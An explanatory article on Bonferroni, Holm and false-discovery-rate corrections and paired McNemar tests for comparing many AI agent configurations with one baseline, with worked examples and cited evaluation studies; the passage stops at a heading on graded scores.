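# The Bonferroni correction for comparing many agent configurations with one baseline, and how it compares with Holm and false-discovery-rate methods

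## Why testing many configurations produces false winners

The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of a false alarm low when an analyst runs several statistical tests at once. It divides the usual significance threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests and an overall threshold of 0.05, each test uses a threshold of 0.005. The correction is simple, but critics often call it too strict. It matters to developers of AI agents because they rarely test one change at a time.

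An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter and acting on the results. A program around the model, called the scaffold or harness, controls what input the model receives and when the work stops. Researchers increasingly evaluate the two together, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as a pairing of model and scaffold. An agent configuration is one complete setup, including the model, prompt, tools, memory, search method and scaffold. Changing any of these gives a new configuration, so the number of candidates grows quickly. The baseline is the configuration the developer compares all the others with, usually the version already in use.

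The comparison uses a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the results. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 problems from real software projects, and automated tests decide whether the agent has solved each one. Developers treat those problems as a sample from the much larger population of tasks that the agent will meet later. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which covers the broader universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

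For each configuration, the null hypothesis is that it and the baseline do equally well in the population of tasks. Even when that is true, the two will almost never get the same score, because the benchmark may happen to contain more tasks that suit one of them, and because the same agent gives different results when run twice on the same tasks.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary when the same setup is run repeatedly. They ran twelve setups (three models, two scaffolds and two settings for the randomness of the model's output) ten times each on the 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts in all. Each setup's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One setup solved 31.4% of the tasks on average, with individual runs ranging from 28.8% to 32.4%. Setting the randomness to zero did not remove the variation, because the software that serves the model introduces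 small numerical differences.

Random variation can also change which configuration wins on a single task with a continuous score. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts late flights, running each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. The typical spread between identical runs (a standard deviation of 0.0107 on their accuracy measure) was larger than the gap between the best and worst of the six averages (0.0095). When they compared two pairings that shared a model, using three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28 to 44% of the possible draws.

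### What a single test promises

A significance test is meant to separate such accidents from real differences. It produces a p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The analyst chooses a threshold α in advance, usually 0.05, and calls a difference significant if the p-value is no larger than α. When the null hypothesis is true, a test at α = 0.05 will still produce a false positive, a declared difference where none exists, in about one experiment in twenty.

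The opposite mistake is to miss a difference that exists. Power is the probability of detecting such a difference, and it depends on the size of the difference, the amount of noise and the threshold. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculate that 80% power at the 0.05 threshold would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent for the differences they observed between agents on one model. Every correction for multiple testing makes the threshold stricter and so requires more runs for the same power, which is why it matters if a correction is stricter than necessary.

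The 5% is how often the test errs over many experiments in which the null hypothesis holds. It does not mean that a particular significant result has a 5% chance of being wrong. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) include that reading among the 25 misinterpretations they correct in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. They also stress that a p-value is calculated on the assumption that nobody selected it for presentation because it was small. A developer who tries ten configurations and reports the best one violates that assumption, even if each of the ten tests was flawless. With ten independent tests and no real differences, the smallest of the ten p-values falls below 0.067 half the time.

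### Ten copies of the baseline

Suppose a developer makes ten copies of the baseline, gives them names such as "long memory" and "planner v2", and runs each on the benchmark. The copies are identical to the baseline, so every null hypothesis is true and any significant difference is a false positive. How likely is at least one false positive?

The ten comparisons form a family, the set of comparisons over which the developer wants to control an error rate. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. To calculate it, start with one test. If its null hypothesis is true, it avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α. If the m tests are independent, their probabilities multiply, and all of them avoid a false positive with probability (1 − α)^m. The chance that at least one goes wrong is what remains:

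FWER = 1 − (1 − α)^m

*Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials* (Choodari-Oskooei, Bratton and colleagues, 2020) gives the same derivation for two separate trials, where the result is just under 10% at α = 0.05. The results for larger numbers of independent tests at the same threshold are below.

| Number of tests (m) | Chance of at least one false positive | Expected number of false positives (mα) |
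|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |

With ten independent comparisons, the developer has a 60% chance of no false positives, a 32% chance of exactly one and a 9% chance of two or more. A two-sided test looks for differences in either direction, so about half of its false positives are copies that seem worse than the baseline, and the chance of at least one false winner among the ten is about 22%. A one-sided test at 0.05 looks only for improvements, so all of its false positives are false winners, and the chance of at least one is 40%.

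Renamed copies of the baseline are the worst case for the FWER. Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues note that the FWER is highest when every null hypothesis is true. A configuration that really is better than the baseline cannot give a false positive. A developer does not know beforehand how many candidates are effectively copies, but a correction that limits the FWER when all of them are copies also limits it when only some are.

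*SPRING-5* (Guan Zheng Huang, 2026), a benchmark for methods that rewrite the documentation of an agent's tools, compared repeated evaluations of byte-identical documentation. It counted a "win" whenever one evaluation cost less than 0.90 times as much as the other, which is a conventional cut-off. Wins made up 11.9% of the comparisons on the weaker of two models and 9.2% on the stronger. Because the cut-off is a fixed ratio rather than a significance level, it does not limit the error rate to 5%. At 11.9% per comparison, ten independent comparisons would produce at least one spurious win 72% of the time.

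The last column of the table, the average number of false positives, is mα for m tests of true null hypotheses, because each test contributes α. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, gives the example of twenty independent tests, one of which will on average come up significant, and warns that papers reporting a sweep across many configurations are particularly at risk of false positives. The average is the same even if the tests are not independent. If ten copies are so closely correlated that they all pass or all fail the test, the developer gets ten false positives in one experiment out of twenty and none in the other nineteen. The average is still half a false positive per experiment, but the FWER falls from 40% for independent tests to 5%.

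With many tests, a useful first check is to compare the number of significant results with the number expected by chance. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, ran 60 tests of whether particular kinds of prompt edits were associated with gains or losses in accuracy. If none of the associations were real, about three would be expected to reach p < 0.05, but eleven did. This excess could still be due to chance, because false positives can cluster when tests depend on one another, and the count doesn't show which of the eleven are real. Two remained significant after a correction for the 60 tests.

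Gong and Wen's correction controls the false discovery rate (FDR) instead of the FWER. The FDR is the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant, with the share counted as zero when no difference is significant. Controlling the FWER limits the probability of any false positive, while controlling the FDR allows a few as long as they make up a small fraction of the significant differences on average. For the ten renamed copies, the two rates are identical because every significant difference is false. The share of false positives is 100% if any difference is significant and zero otherwise, so the FDR equals the probability of at least one false positive, which is the FWER. The rates diverge when some configurations really do differ from the baseline.

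### Why a shared baseline ties the tests together

The 40% figure for ten configurations assumes that the tests are independent. In agent comparisons they almost never are, because developers run the baseline once and compare every configuration with that same run, on the same tasks.

The setup that averaged 31.4% in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues scored 28.8% in its worst run and 32.4% in its best. If the worst run had served as the baseline, every renamed copy of the setup with a typical run would have looked 2.6 points better. If the best run had served instead, each of those copies would have looked a point worse. Because the ten comparisons use the same baseline run, luck in that run shifts every difference in the same direction.

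Sharing the tasks has a similar effect. A task's general difficulty mostly cancels out because a hard task lowers both configurations' scores, but the baseline's particular weaknesses do not. If the benchmark happens to include many tasks of a kind that the baseline handles badly, every configuration without that weakness gains an advantage over it. Rerunning the baseline for each comparison would remove the shared luck of the run but not the effect of sharing tasks.

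Wei-Jung Huang (2026) makes the same point about leaderboards in *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size*, since comparing A with B and A with C uses A twice. On SWE-bench Verified data, intervals that accounted for this reuse were more than twice as wide as those that treated the pairs as independent.

Positive correlation usually lowers the FWER. The average number of false positives stays at mα, but they tend to occur together, so a larger share of experiments contains none. Lee, Brown and colleagues (2021) describe this in *Statistical consideration when adding new arms to ongoing clinical trials* for medical trials that test several treatments against one control group. Sharing the control group makes at least one false positive less likely than running separate trials would, but still more likely than in a single test. They also warn that when an unusual control group causes one false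 positive, it will probably cause others. Similarly, if four agent configurations all beat the baseline, the results may seem to confirm each other even though one bad run of the baseline could explain all four.

Dependence between tests can remove most of the inflation expected from repeated tries and still leave the false-positive rate at about double its intended level. This happened in an experiment on data analysis by language models. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), eleven models each analysed 240 experiments from which the researchers had removed any true effect. A model had ten rounds to look for a program that adjusts the estimated effect, saw the p-value of each attempt, and reported on its final program. The false-positive rate was 9.6 to 12.5%, depending on the model, where a single test with no search would give 5%. Reporting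 the best of ten independent tests would have given 40%, but these ten analyses all used the same outcomes, so their results could not differ very much. Choosing the most significant of a model's programs on the complete data gave a similar range, 8.8 to 12.1%. When each program had to be final before the next batch of data arrived, the rate was 5.4 to 7.9%.

### A simulation with four equal models

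Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, measured this problem by simulating four models of exactly equal ability answering the same 400 questions. The correlation between any two models' expected scores across questions was 0.5. The study tested all six pairs of models at α = 0.05 and repeated the simulation 2,000 times. Since the models were equal, every significant difference was a false positive.

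| Procedure | Share of replications with at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| Six tests, independence formula | 0.265 |
| Six tests, simulated, no correction | 0.192 |
| Six tests, simulated, Bonferroni correction | 0.042 |
| One omnibus test, simulated | 0.052 |

Without a correction, about 384 of the 2,000 replications, a rate of 0.192, contained at least one false positive. That is nearly four times the 5% that a reader of any one of the tests would assume, but less than the 0.265 predicted by the formula for independent tests. The simulation's standard error is only 0.009, so chance does not explain the gap between 0.192 and 0.265. Mandujano Reyes attributes the gap to the overlap between the tests, which draw on the same four models, and advises against using the figure for independent tests to check simulated error rates.

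The Bonferroni correction, which here meant testing each pair at 0.05/6, or about 0.0083, brought the rate down to 0.042. The omnibus test needs no such correction because it is a single test of whether the four models differ at all, and its rate of 0.052 is about what a correct test at 0.05 should give. But it doesn't identify which model is better, so naming a winner still requires individual comparisons, with a correction. The simulation gives only weak evidence for Bonferroni's reputation for strictness, since the standard error is 0.005 and 0.042 is less than two standard errors below the 0.05 target.

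Mandujano Reyes compared every model with every other, while a developer with a baseline and three new configurations would run three tests, for which the independence formula gives 14%. The developer's tests also overlap more, because they all share the baseline. When four models are compared in all six pairs, some comparisons share no model, such as A with B and C with D.

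## Deciding which comparisons to count together

Comparing every pair of configurations takes more tests than comparing each new one with the baseline. With k new configurations and one baseline, there are k comparisons with the baseline and k(k + 1)/2 pairs in total. Ten new configurations therefore take 10 tests against the baseline, or 55 for all pairs. At an overall significance level of 0.05, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005 for 10 tests and about 0.0009 for 55.

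A developer who only wants to know whether to replace the baseline needs just the ten tests that compare a candidate with it. The other 45 tests compare the candidates with each other, which matters only if two or more of them beat the baseline. Even then, the developer can deploy the one with the highest score without claiming that it is significantly better than the runner-up. A published ranking of all eleven systems needs all 55 tests, because readers will take every position as a claim.

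A workable rule is to include in the family every comparison that could have produced the result the developer announces. The developer should write the family down before seeing any scores, because afterwards some grouping will nearly always make a favourite result significant. Researchers call a dated, public plan of this kind a preregistration.

### Benchmarks, metrics and base models

Suppose the ten configurations run on three benchmarks. If each benchmark has its own family of ten tests, the threshold stays at 0.005. If all 30 tests form one family, the threshold falls to 0.0017. A configuration's p-value of 0.003 on one benchmark would then be significant with separate families but not with a joint one.

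Both counts are legitimate, but they limit different errors. With three separate families, each has up to a 5% chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one across all three can reach 15%. That risk is acceptable when each benchmark informs its own decision, for example when one represents a coding product and another a customer-service product. If the developer will announce a win on whichever benchmark shows one, all 30 tests belong in one family.

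The developer can also use three benchmarks without tripling the number of comparisons. One way is to average the three scores, which leaves a single test per configuration. Another is to declare a configuration a winner only if it beats the baseline on all three benchmarks, each tested at 0.005. A configuration that is no better than the baseline on one benchmark has at most a 0.5% chance of passing that test, so the combined risk of a false winner among ten configurations is still at most 5%. This rule reduces power, because a good configuration has to reach significance three times.

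The developer also has to decide whether to count tests on different metrics and base models (the language models inside the agent) together. Tests of cost or number of steps belong in the family if a reduction in either would also count as a success, but not if the developer names the share of tasks solved as the primary metric and reports the others without claiming significance.

| Tests in one family, for ten new configurations | m | Threshold (0.05/m) |
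|---|---|---|
| Against the baseline, one benchmark | 10 | 0.005 |
| Against the baseline, three benchmarks | 30 | 0.0017 |
| All pairs, one benchmark | 55 | 0.0009 |
| Against the baseline, three benchmarks, two metrics | 60 | 0.0008 |
| The same 60 tests on each of four base models | 240 | 0.0002 |

### What recent agent studies did

*MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treated all ten of its comparisons as a single family. The study compared a memory system that lets agents reuse each other's experience with five alternatives on two metrics, accuracy and the number of steps. This design has one new system and five baselines, rather than many configurations and one baseline, but the comparisons are counted the same way. The study corrected the ten p-values with Holm's method, a refinement of Bonferroni, and all ten differences were significant.

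With plain Bonferroni, the significance of two of the ten comparisons would have depended on the choice of family. The p-values for accuracy against one competitor and for steps against another were both 0.00684. That is above the threshold of 0.005 for a family of ten, but below the threshold of 0.01 that would apply if each metric had its own family of five. Either choice is defensible if made in advance, but a researcher who chooses after seeing the p-values can pick the family that gives the result they want.

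The study covered three language models and four task settings. Testing each of the twelve combinations separately would have required 120 tests, so Liao and colleagues instead used the combinations as the data points within each test. The results therefore describe MemCo's tendency across combinations and do not establish a gain on any particular model. The researchers acknowledge that the twelve points are not fully independent, because they share models and tasks.

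*What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026) studied which stored memories about a user an assistant should see, and in what format. It used different corrections for different families of tests. Liu and Ding controlled the false discovery rate in one preregistered family of eight tests, which covered two kinds of failure on four language models. Five of the eight raw p-values were below 0.05, and two remained significant after correction. They used Holm's method for other families and, as planned, reported uncorrected p-values elsewhere. Nothing limits the chance of a false positive across the whole paper, so a reader has to check which family each result came from. This hardly matters for the main results, because the uncorrected p-values for the two methods' overall reduction in failures were 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ and 4.1 × 10⁻¹², and both would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction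 for 100,000 tests.

When a paper has several families of tests, it is clearer to state which one its claims are based on. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored conversations between models by the final paragraph of each reply and, separately, by the full reply. They corrected within each set of tests, but named the final-paragraph set as primary and stated that they controlled the paper's family-wise error rate only for that set.

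In *INQUEST*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues (2026) did not correct for multiple comparisons. Their agent looks for the faulty code behind a bug report, and they called a difference significant when its 95% interval excluded zero. They argued that the differences the paper relies on are far from zero, apart from one that they describe as small. This is convincing for the main findings. Their agent named a faulty function first 14.1 percentage points more often than the same model working without a fixed procedure, with an interval from 13.5 to 14.7, and no plausible correction would change that result. The exception is a lead of 0.7 points in finding the right file, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.2. That corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.006, which would miss the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005 for a family of ten comparisons.

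The argument does not cover every comparison, though. On the 918 reports for which a competing agent gave a usable answer, INQUEST's lead in ranking the right file first was 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 6.4. The p-value is about 0.013, which is not significant after a Bonferroni correction for five comparisons. Skipping the correction does no harm when the differences are very large, but it leaves readers to judge the borderline ones themselves.

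### Attempts that never reach the report

A developer who tries ten configurations and reports the best three has still run ten tests. Dividing 0.05 by three gives a threshold of 0.0167. If the ten tests are independent and there are no real differences, at least one p-value will fall below that threshold about 15% of the time. The discarded configurations count because any of them would have appeared in the report if it had done well.

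The best-documented case in AI evaluation is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many variants privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. It identified 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. If a developer tested 27 copies of a baseline independently at the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive would be 75%.

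The researchers, several of whom worked at the model developer Cohere, entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models to see how much noise there was to exploit. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena, the leaderboard's operator, replied that the two scores' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a provider benefits from ordinary noise when it can publish the highest of many scores.

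The size of the benefit is disputed. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between variants, and put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes come in. A rough calculation suggests that noise alone would produce a modest gain of about 22 points. The intervals for the identical copies were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score two standard errors too high. Much larger gains would require real differences between the variants, so they would partly reflect genuine improvement.

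Unreported choices in the analysis have the same effect as unreported configurations. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* describes simulated medical datasets with no real association, each analysed in 48 ways. At least one of the 48 analyses was significant in about 70% of datasets with 100 patients and 76% of those with 3,000. An agent developer can similarly choose whether a timeout counts as a failure, which broken tasks to exclude, and how many attempts the agent gets at each task. If these rules are fixed in advance, they don't add to the number of comparisons to correct for.

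An abandoned attempt belongs in the family if it could have produced a winning score. A configuration that the developer stopped halfway because its score looked poor therefore counts, but one that crashed on launch because of a missing password does not. Counting is harder with automatic prompt optimisers, which may try hundreds of versions of a prompt and base each on the scores of earlier ones. It is simpler to let the optimiser search freely on one set of tasks and test only its final prompt on another.

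### Whether separate questions need a correction

Some researchers reject routine correction. Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, argued that correction reduces false positives only by making researchers miss more real effects. In his view, the practice rests on a "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for any observation, while empirical science assumes that nature follows regular laws. He thought researchers should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong. Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, added that correction makes the meaning of one finding depend on how many other tests the researcher ran. He preferred that researchers simply describe which tests they did and why.

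Perneger's complaint also applies to agent configurations. Suppose a configuration with a new search method beats the baseline with p = 0.01. If the developer tested nothing else, the result is significant. If the developer also tested nine unrelated prompts, the Bonferroni threshold drops to 0.005 and the result is no longer significant, even though the prompts have no bearing on how well the search method works.

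The answer depends on what the developer is claiming. If the search method was the question from the start, and the developer would have reported its result whatever happened to the prompts, the claim is about one configuration and its false-positive rate is 5%, so no correction is needed. But if the developer ran all ten and picked the search method because it had the smallest p-value, the claim is that at least one of the ten configurations beats the baseline. That claim needs a correction for all ten comparisons, even though the data on the search method are the same. With ten independent tests and no real differences, the smallest p-value is 0.01 or lower in nearly 10% of experiments. To tell which case applies, the developer can ask whether they would have announced a different configuration if it had come out on top.

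The Bonferroni correction allows a statement about each individual hypothesis, because it limits the family-wise error rate even when only some of the null hypotheses are true. Andrew Frane makes this point in his reply to both critics, rebutting the charge that Bonferroni concerns only the universal null hypothesis.

Rothman is right that correction reduces statistical power. But a developer can test a promising configuration again without declaring its result significant. The developer needs the correction only when claiming to have found an improvement.

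Medical researchers have debated the same question for trials that compare several treatments with one control group, which closely resemble comparisons of agent configurations with a baseline. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, argue that correction should not be compulsory when the treatments are distinct. Nobody would have asked for a correction if each treatment had been tested in its own trial. Wason and Robertson (2020), in *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials*, describe the same choice between limiting the chance of any false positive in the trial and treating it as several parallel trials, and argue for controlling the false discovery rate.

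*The use of complex clinical trials* (Nguyen, Kästel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration generally does not recommend a correction when a trial tests several treatments for one disease, but requires one when it tests different doses or formulations of the same drug. The reason is that testing several doses gives one product several chances to succeed.

In practice, clinical trials do not consistently correct more often when their treatments are closely related. *Multiplicity adjustment approaches in publicly funded multi-arm trials* (Lee, Jacques and colleagues, 2025) examined 90 British trials with results and found that 33 had corrected for multiple comparisons in the analysis, most often with Bonferroni. Trials of closely related treatments corrected no more often than trials of distinct ones (12 of 36 against 7 of 15). *Correcting for multiple-testing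 in multi-arm trials* (Wason and colleagues, 2014) had found corrections in 49% of 59 trials overall and in 67% of those testing doses or regimens of one treatment, a difference in the expected direction. The reporting guideline for such trials does require researchers to state whether they corrected, but 34 of the 90 British reports did not mention it.

A company that tests ten variants of its agent will adopt whichever works, so a correction is appropriate, as it would be for ten doses of one drug. An independent laboratory that tests ten companies' agents against a common baseline has a better case for treating the comparisons as separate questions, provided it reports all ten. A customer who uses those results to buy the top agent is again choosing the best of ten, and should allow for that.

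### Making the family smaller

The most useful way to reduce the number of tests is to screen and then confirm. The developer tries all ten configurations on development tasks, chooses two by any method, and compares those two with the baseline on fresh tasks. The final family has two tests, each with a threshold of 0.025 instead of 0.005.

This works because luck on the development tasks does not carry over to the new ones. However the developer picked the two finalists, a finalist that is no better than the baseline has at most a 2.5% chance of a false positive on the new tasks, so the chance of at least one false positive is at most 5%. The final test must use only the new tasks, and the baseline must be rerun on them too. Including the development results would bias the test in the finalists' favor, since they may have been selected partly because they got lucky on those tasks.

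When the supply of tasks is fixed, screening leaves fewer tasks for the final test. At 80% power, raising the significance threshold from 0.005 to 0.025 reduces the number of tasks needed by a little under 30%. A developer with 500 tasks can therefore use about 140 for screening and test the two finalists on the other 360, with roughly the same power as testing all ten configurations on the full 500. The two-stage plan requires less computing, with about 2,600 attempts including the baseline, compared with 5,500 for the single-stage plan. However, 140 tasks may be too few to get the best configuration into the final two.

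Liu and Ding show why confirmation matters. While designing their system, they chose a memory format because it cut one type of failure from 9.9% to 2.2% on one language model (p = 0.039). When they later compared it with another format on four models, none of the differences was significant. On a separate benchmark, the two formats differed by 0.8 percentage points (p = 0.43). The original advantage may have been luck or specific to one model, but it would not have justified a general claim in either case.

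The fresh tasks must not have been used during development. Sehgal and colleagues settled INQUEST's prompts using two small pilots drawn from the tasks they later used for evaluation. They disclosed this and also reported the main result without the pilot tasks, which is the right remedy when the two sets overlap. Arena also adopted a form of confirmation. When a company has tested more than ten variants in parallel before a release, the leaderboard will mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in.

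When the configurations have a natural order of importance, the developer can test them in that order, each at the full 0.05 level, and stop at the first one that is not significant. This keeps the family-wise error rate to at most 5% without dividing 0.05 by the number of tests. A false positive can occur only if testing reaches the first configuration whose null hypothesis is true and finds it significant, which happens at most 5% of the time. The developer must fix the order in advance, and a poor order can make the method miss real differences, as an example with four configurations shows.

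| Place in the order | p-value | Fixed order, each at 0.05 | Bonferroni, each at 0.0125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | Significant | Significant |
| 2 | 0.04 | Significant | Not significant |
| 3 | 0.20 | Not significant, testing stops | Not significant |
| 4 | 0.001 | No claim possible | Significant |

The developer cannot claim the result for the last configuration, even though it has the strongest evidence of the four. Fixed-order testing therefore suits cases where the order reflects priorities, such as a main benchmark followed by secondary ones. It was the second most common method in the British trials, used in 11 of the 33 that corrected for multiple comparisons.

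Developers usually add configurations to the ones they planned, so it makes sense to reserve part of α for later additions. The thresholds can differ as long as they add up to no more than 0.05. A developer might test ten planned configurations at 0.004 each and keep the remaining 0.01 for two later ones at 0.005 each. If the number of additions is unknown, each can use half of what remains, which gives thresholds of 0.005, then 0.0025, then 0.00125. Without a reserve, adding an eleventh configuration would lower every threshold from 0.005 to 0.0045, and a result already announced as significant at p = 0.0048 would no longer be significant.

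A reserve does not make every late addition valid. *Adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* reports disagreement over whether a new treatment needs a correction at all, but the argument against correcting assumes that interim results did not prompt the addition. A similar problem arises when someone designs an agent configuration after studying which benchmark tasks earlier configurations failed. The new configuration is fitted to those tasks, so a fair test requires new tasks.

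The baseline can also go out of date. Medical statisticians worry about comparing a new treatment with control patients who joined the trial before that treatment was added, because conditions may have changed. An agent's baseline has the same weakness if the provider has updated the underlying model or a website the agent uses has changed, so the developer should rerun the baseline alongside each configuration added later.

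## Getting a valid p-value for each configuration

A correction for multiple comparisons does not fix errors in the individual p-values. If a test at the 0.005 threshold gives a false positive 1% of the time, ten such tests can produce at least one false positive in up to 10% of experiments, instead of the intended maximum of 5%. The developer therefore needs a valid test for each comparison before choosing a correction.

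### Why both agents should run on the same tasks

When a configuration and the baseline run on the same tasks, the developer can compare them task by task. Let A be the configuration's score on a randomly chosen task and B the baseline's. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the two agents tend to solve the same tasks, which makes the difference less noisy. If they ran on separate sets of tasks, the covariance would be zero.

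Suppose the baseline solves 100 of 200 tasks and a new configuration solves 118, a gain of 9 percentage points. A pass/fail score with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.250 for the baseline and 0.242 for the configuration. An unpaired analysis adds these to get a variance of 0.492 for the difference. If both solve 94 of the same tasks, the covariance is 94/200 − 0.59 × 0.50 = 0.175, and a paired analysis subtracts twice this, which reduces the variance to 0.142. The standard error of the gain is 2.7 points for the paired analysis and 5.0 for the unpaired one. With a normal approximation, the p-values are 0.0007 and 0.07, respectively.

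*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) measured how much pairing reduces the number of questions needed, using real data from 40 comparisons among five small open-weight models on four benchmarks. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one, with ratios from 1.33 to 5.39. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the reduction in variance as "free" because it requires no additional runs. The developer only has to keep each agent's result on every task, because two overall percentages don't show how often the agents agreed.

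### The exact McNemar test

Quinn McNemar published the standard paired test for pass/fail scores in 1947. It uses only the discordant pairs, the tasks that one agent solves and the other fails, because tasks that both solve or both fail don't show which agent is better. Let b be the number of tasks that only the new configuration solves (its wins) and c the number that only the baseline solves (its losses).

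If the null hypothesis is true, each discordant pair is equally likely to be a win or a loss. The number of wins then behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin, which is a binomial distribution with probability 1/2. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one, in either direction:

p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, s)] / 2ⁿ

Here n = b + c, s is the smaller of b and c, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If the formula gives more than 1, the p-value is 1.

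A configuration with 20 wins and 5 losses has 25 discordant pairs, which could have fallen in 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 sequences of wins and losses, all equally likely under the null hypothesis. Of these, 1 + 25 + 300 + 2,300 + 12,650 + 53,130 = 68,406 have at most five losses, or 0.204% of the total. Doubling that to include equally lopsided results in the baseline's favour gives p = 0.0041.

In the following constructed example, a developer runs ten configurations and one baseline once each on 200 tasks. Configuration A is the one from the variance calculation above, and B is the one just described. The last column gives the mid-p value, a less strict variant of the exact p-value.

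| Configuration | Wins | Losses | Gain (points) | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 6 | +9.0 | 0.0014 | 0.0009 |
| B | 20 | 5 | +7.5 | 0.0041 | 0.0025 |
| C | 21 | 6 | +7.5 | 0.0059 | 0.0037 |
| D | 19 | 5 | +7.0 | 0.0066 | 0.0041 |
| E | 18 | 5 | +6.5 | 0.0106 | 0.0066 |
| F | 17 | 5 | +6.0 | 0.0169 | 0.0106 |
| G | 20 | 8 | +6.0 | 0.0357 | 0.0241 |
| H | 15 | 9 | +3.0 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
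| I | 12 | 11 | +0.5 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| J | 10 | 13 | −1.5 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

Seven of the ten exact p-values are below 0.05. If all ten configurations were identical to the baseline, the average would be 0.5. F and G both have a net gain of 12 tasks, but their p-values differ considerably because G has more wins and more losses. The number of tasks on which the agents agree doesn't affect the p-value. Twenty wins and five losses would still give a p-value of 0.0041 on 2,000 tasks, although the gain would be only 0.75 percentage points.

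Real evaluations produce similar counts. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on 110 tasks in a networked game engine, lists wins and losses for all 55 pairs of its configurations. Claude Fable 5 at its highest effort setting solved 21 tasks that GPT-5.5 at high effort failed, and failed 8 that GPT-5.5 solved, which gives an exact p-value of 0.024.

The coin-toss model requires the tasks to be independent. Ordinary randomness in an agent's output meets this requirement because it affects each task separately. An outage that disrupts forty consecutive tasks in the baseline's run violates it, so the developer should rerun the affected tasks for every agent before running the significance test.

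### A less strict version

The exact test's error rate never exceeds the stated level, but it is usually well below it. Only certain p-values are possible, and the largest one at or below 0.05 may be much smaller. With 20 discordant pairs, for example, a 15–5 split gives p = 0.041 and a 14–6 split gives p = 0.115, so the true error rate at the 0.05 level is 4.1%. With fewer pairs, the gaps between possible p-values are larger.

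The mid-p value reduces this strictness by counting only half the probability of the observed split. For the two-sided test, we subtract C(n, s)/2ⁿ from the exact p-value. For configuration B, we subtract 53,130/33,554,432 = 0.0016, which leaves 0.0025. When a configuration has more wins than losses, its mid-p value equals the exact p-value it would have had with one more win, so the mid-p value for D (19–5) equals the exact p-value for B (20–5).

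*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) calculated the error rates of several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a stated level of 5%, the exact test's false-positive rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The usual approximation, which compares (b − c)/√(b + c) with a normal distribution, averaged 4.3% but exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, by at most 0.4 percentage points. These averages are probably lower than in typical studies because the scenarios included many success rates close to 0 or 100%. To detect a difference of 25 percentage points with 80% power, the exact test needed 49 pairs on average and the mid-p test needed 43.

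Fagerland and colleagues recommend never using the exact test, but they examined only the 5% level, so their advice is less reliable for a developer who will apply a correction. With eight discordant pairs, an 8–0 split has a mid-p value of 0.0039 and so counts as significant at the 0.5% level, even though a split of 8–0 or 0–8 happens by chance 0.78% of the time. The error rate averaged over experiments with different numbers of discordant pairs may still be below 0.5%, but this isn't guaranteed. The exact test is better when the developer needs a guaranteed limit on the false-positive rate, and the mid-p test is better when missing a real improvement would be worse than a false positive.

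Either way, the developer should choose before seeing the results. In the constructed example, C and D have exact p-values above 0.005 and mid-p values below it. Even large benchmarks have borderline cases. On 10,042 questions, Kotawala found a 0.46-point gap between two models for which the normal approximation gave p = 0.049 and the exact test gave p = 0.054.

### Tests for graded scores

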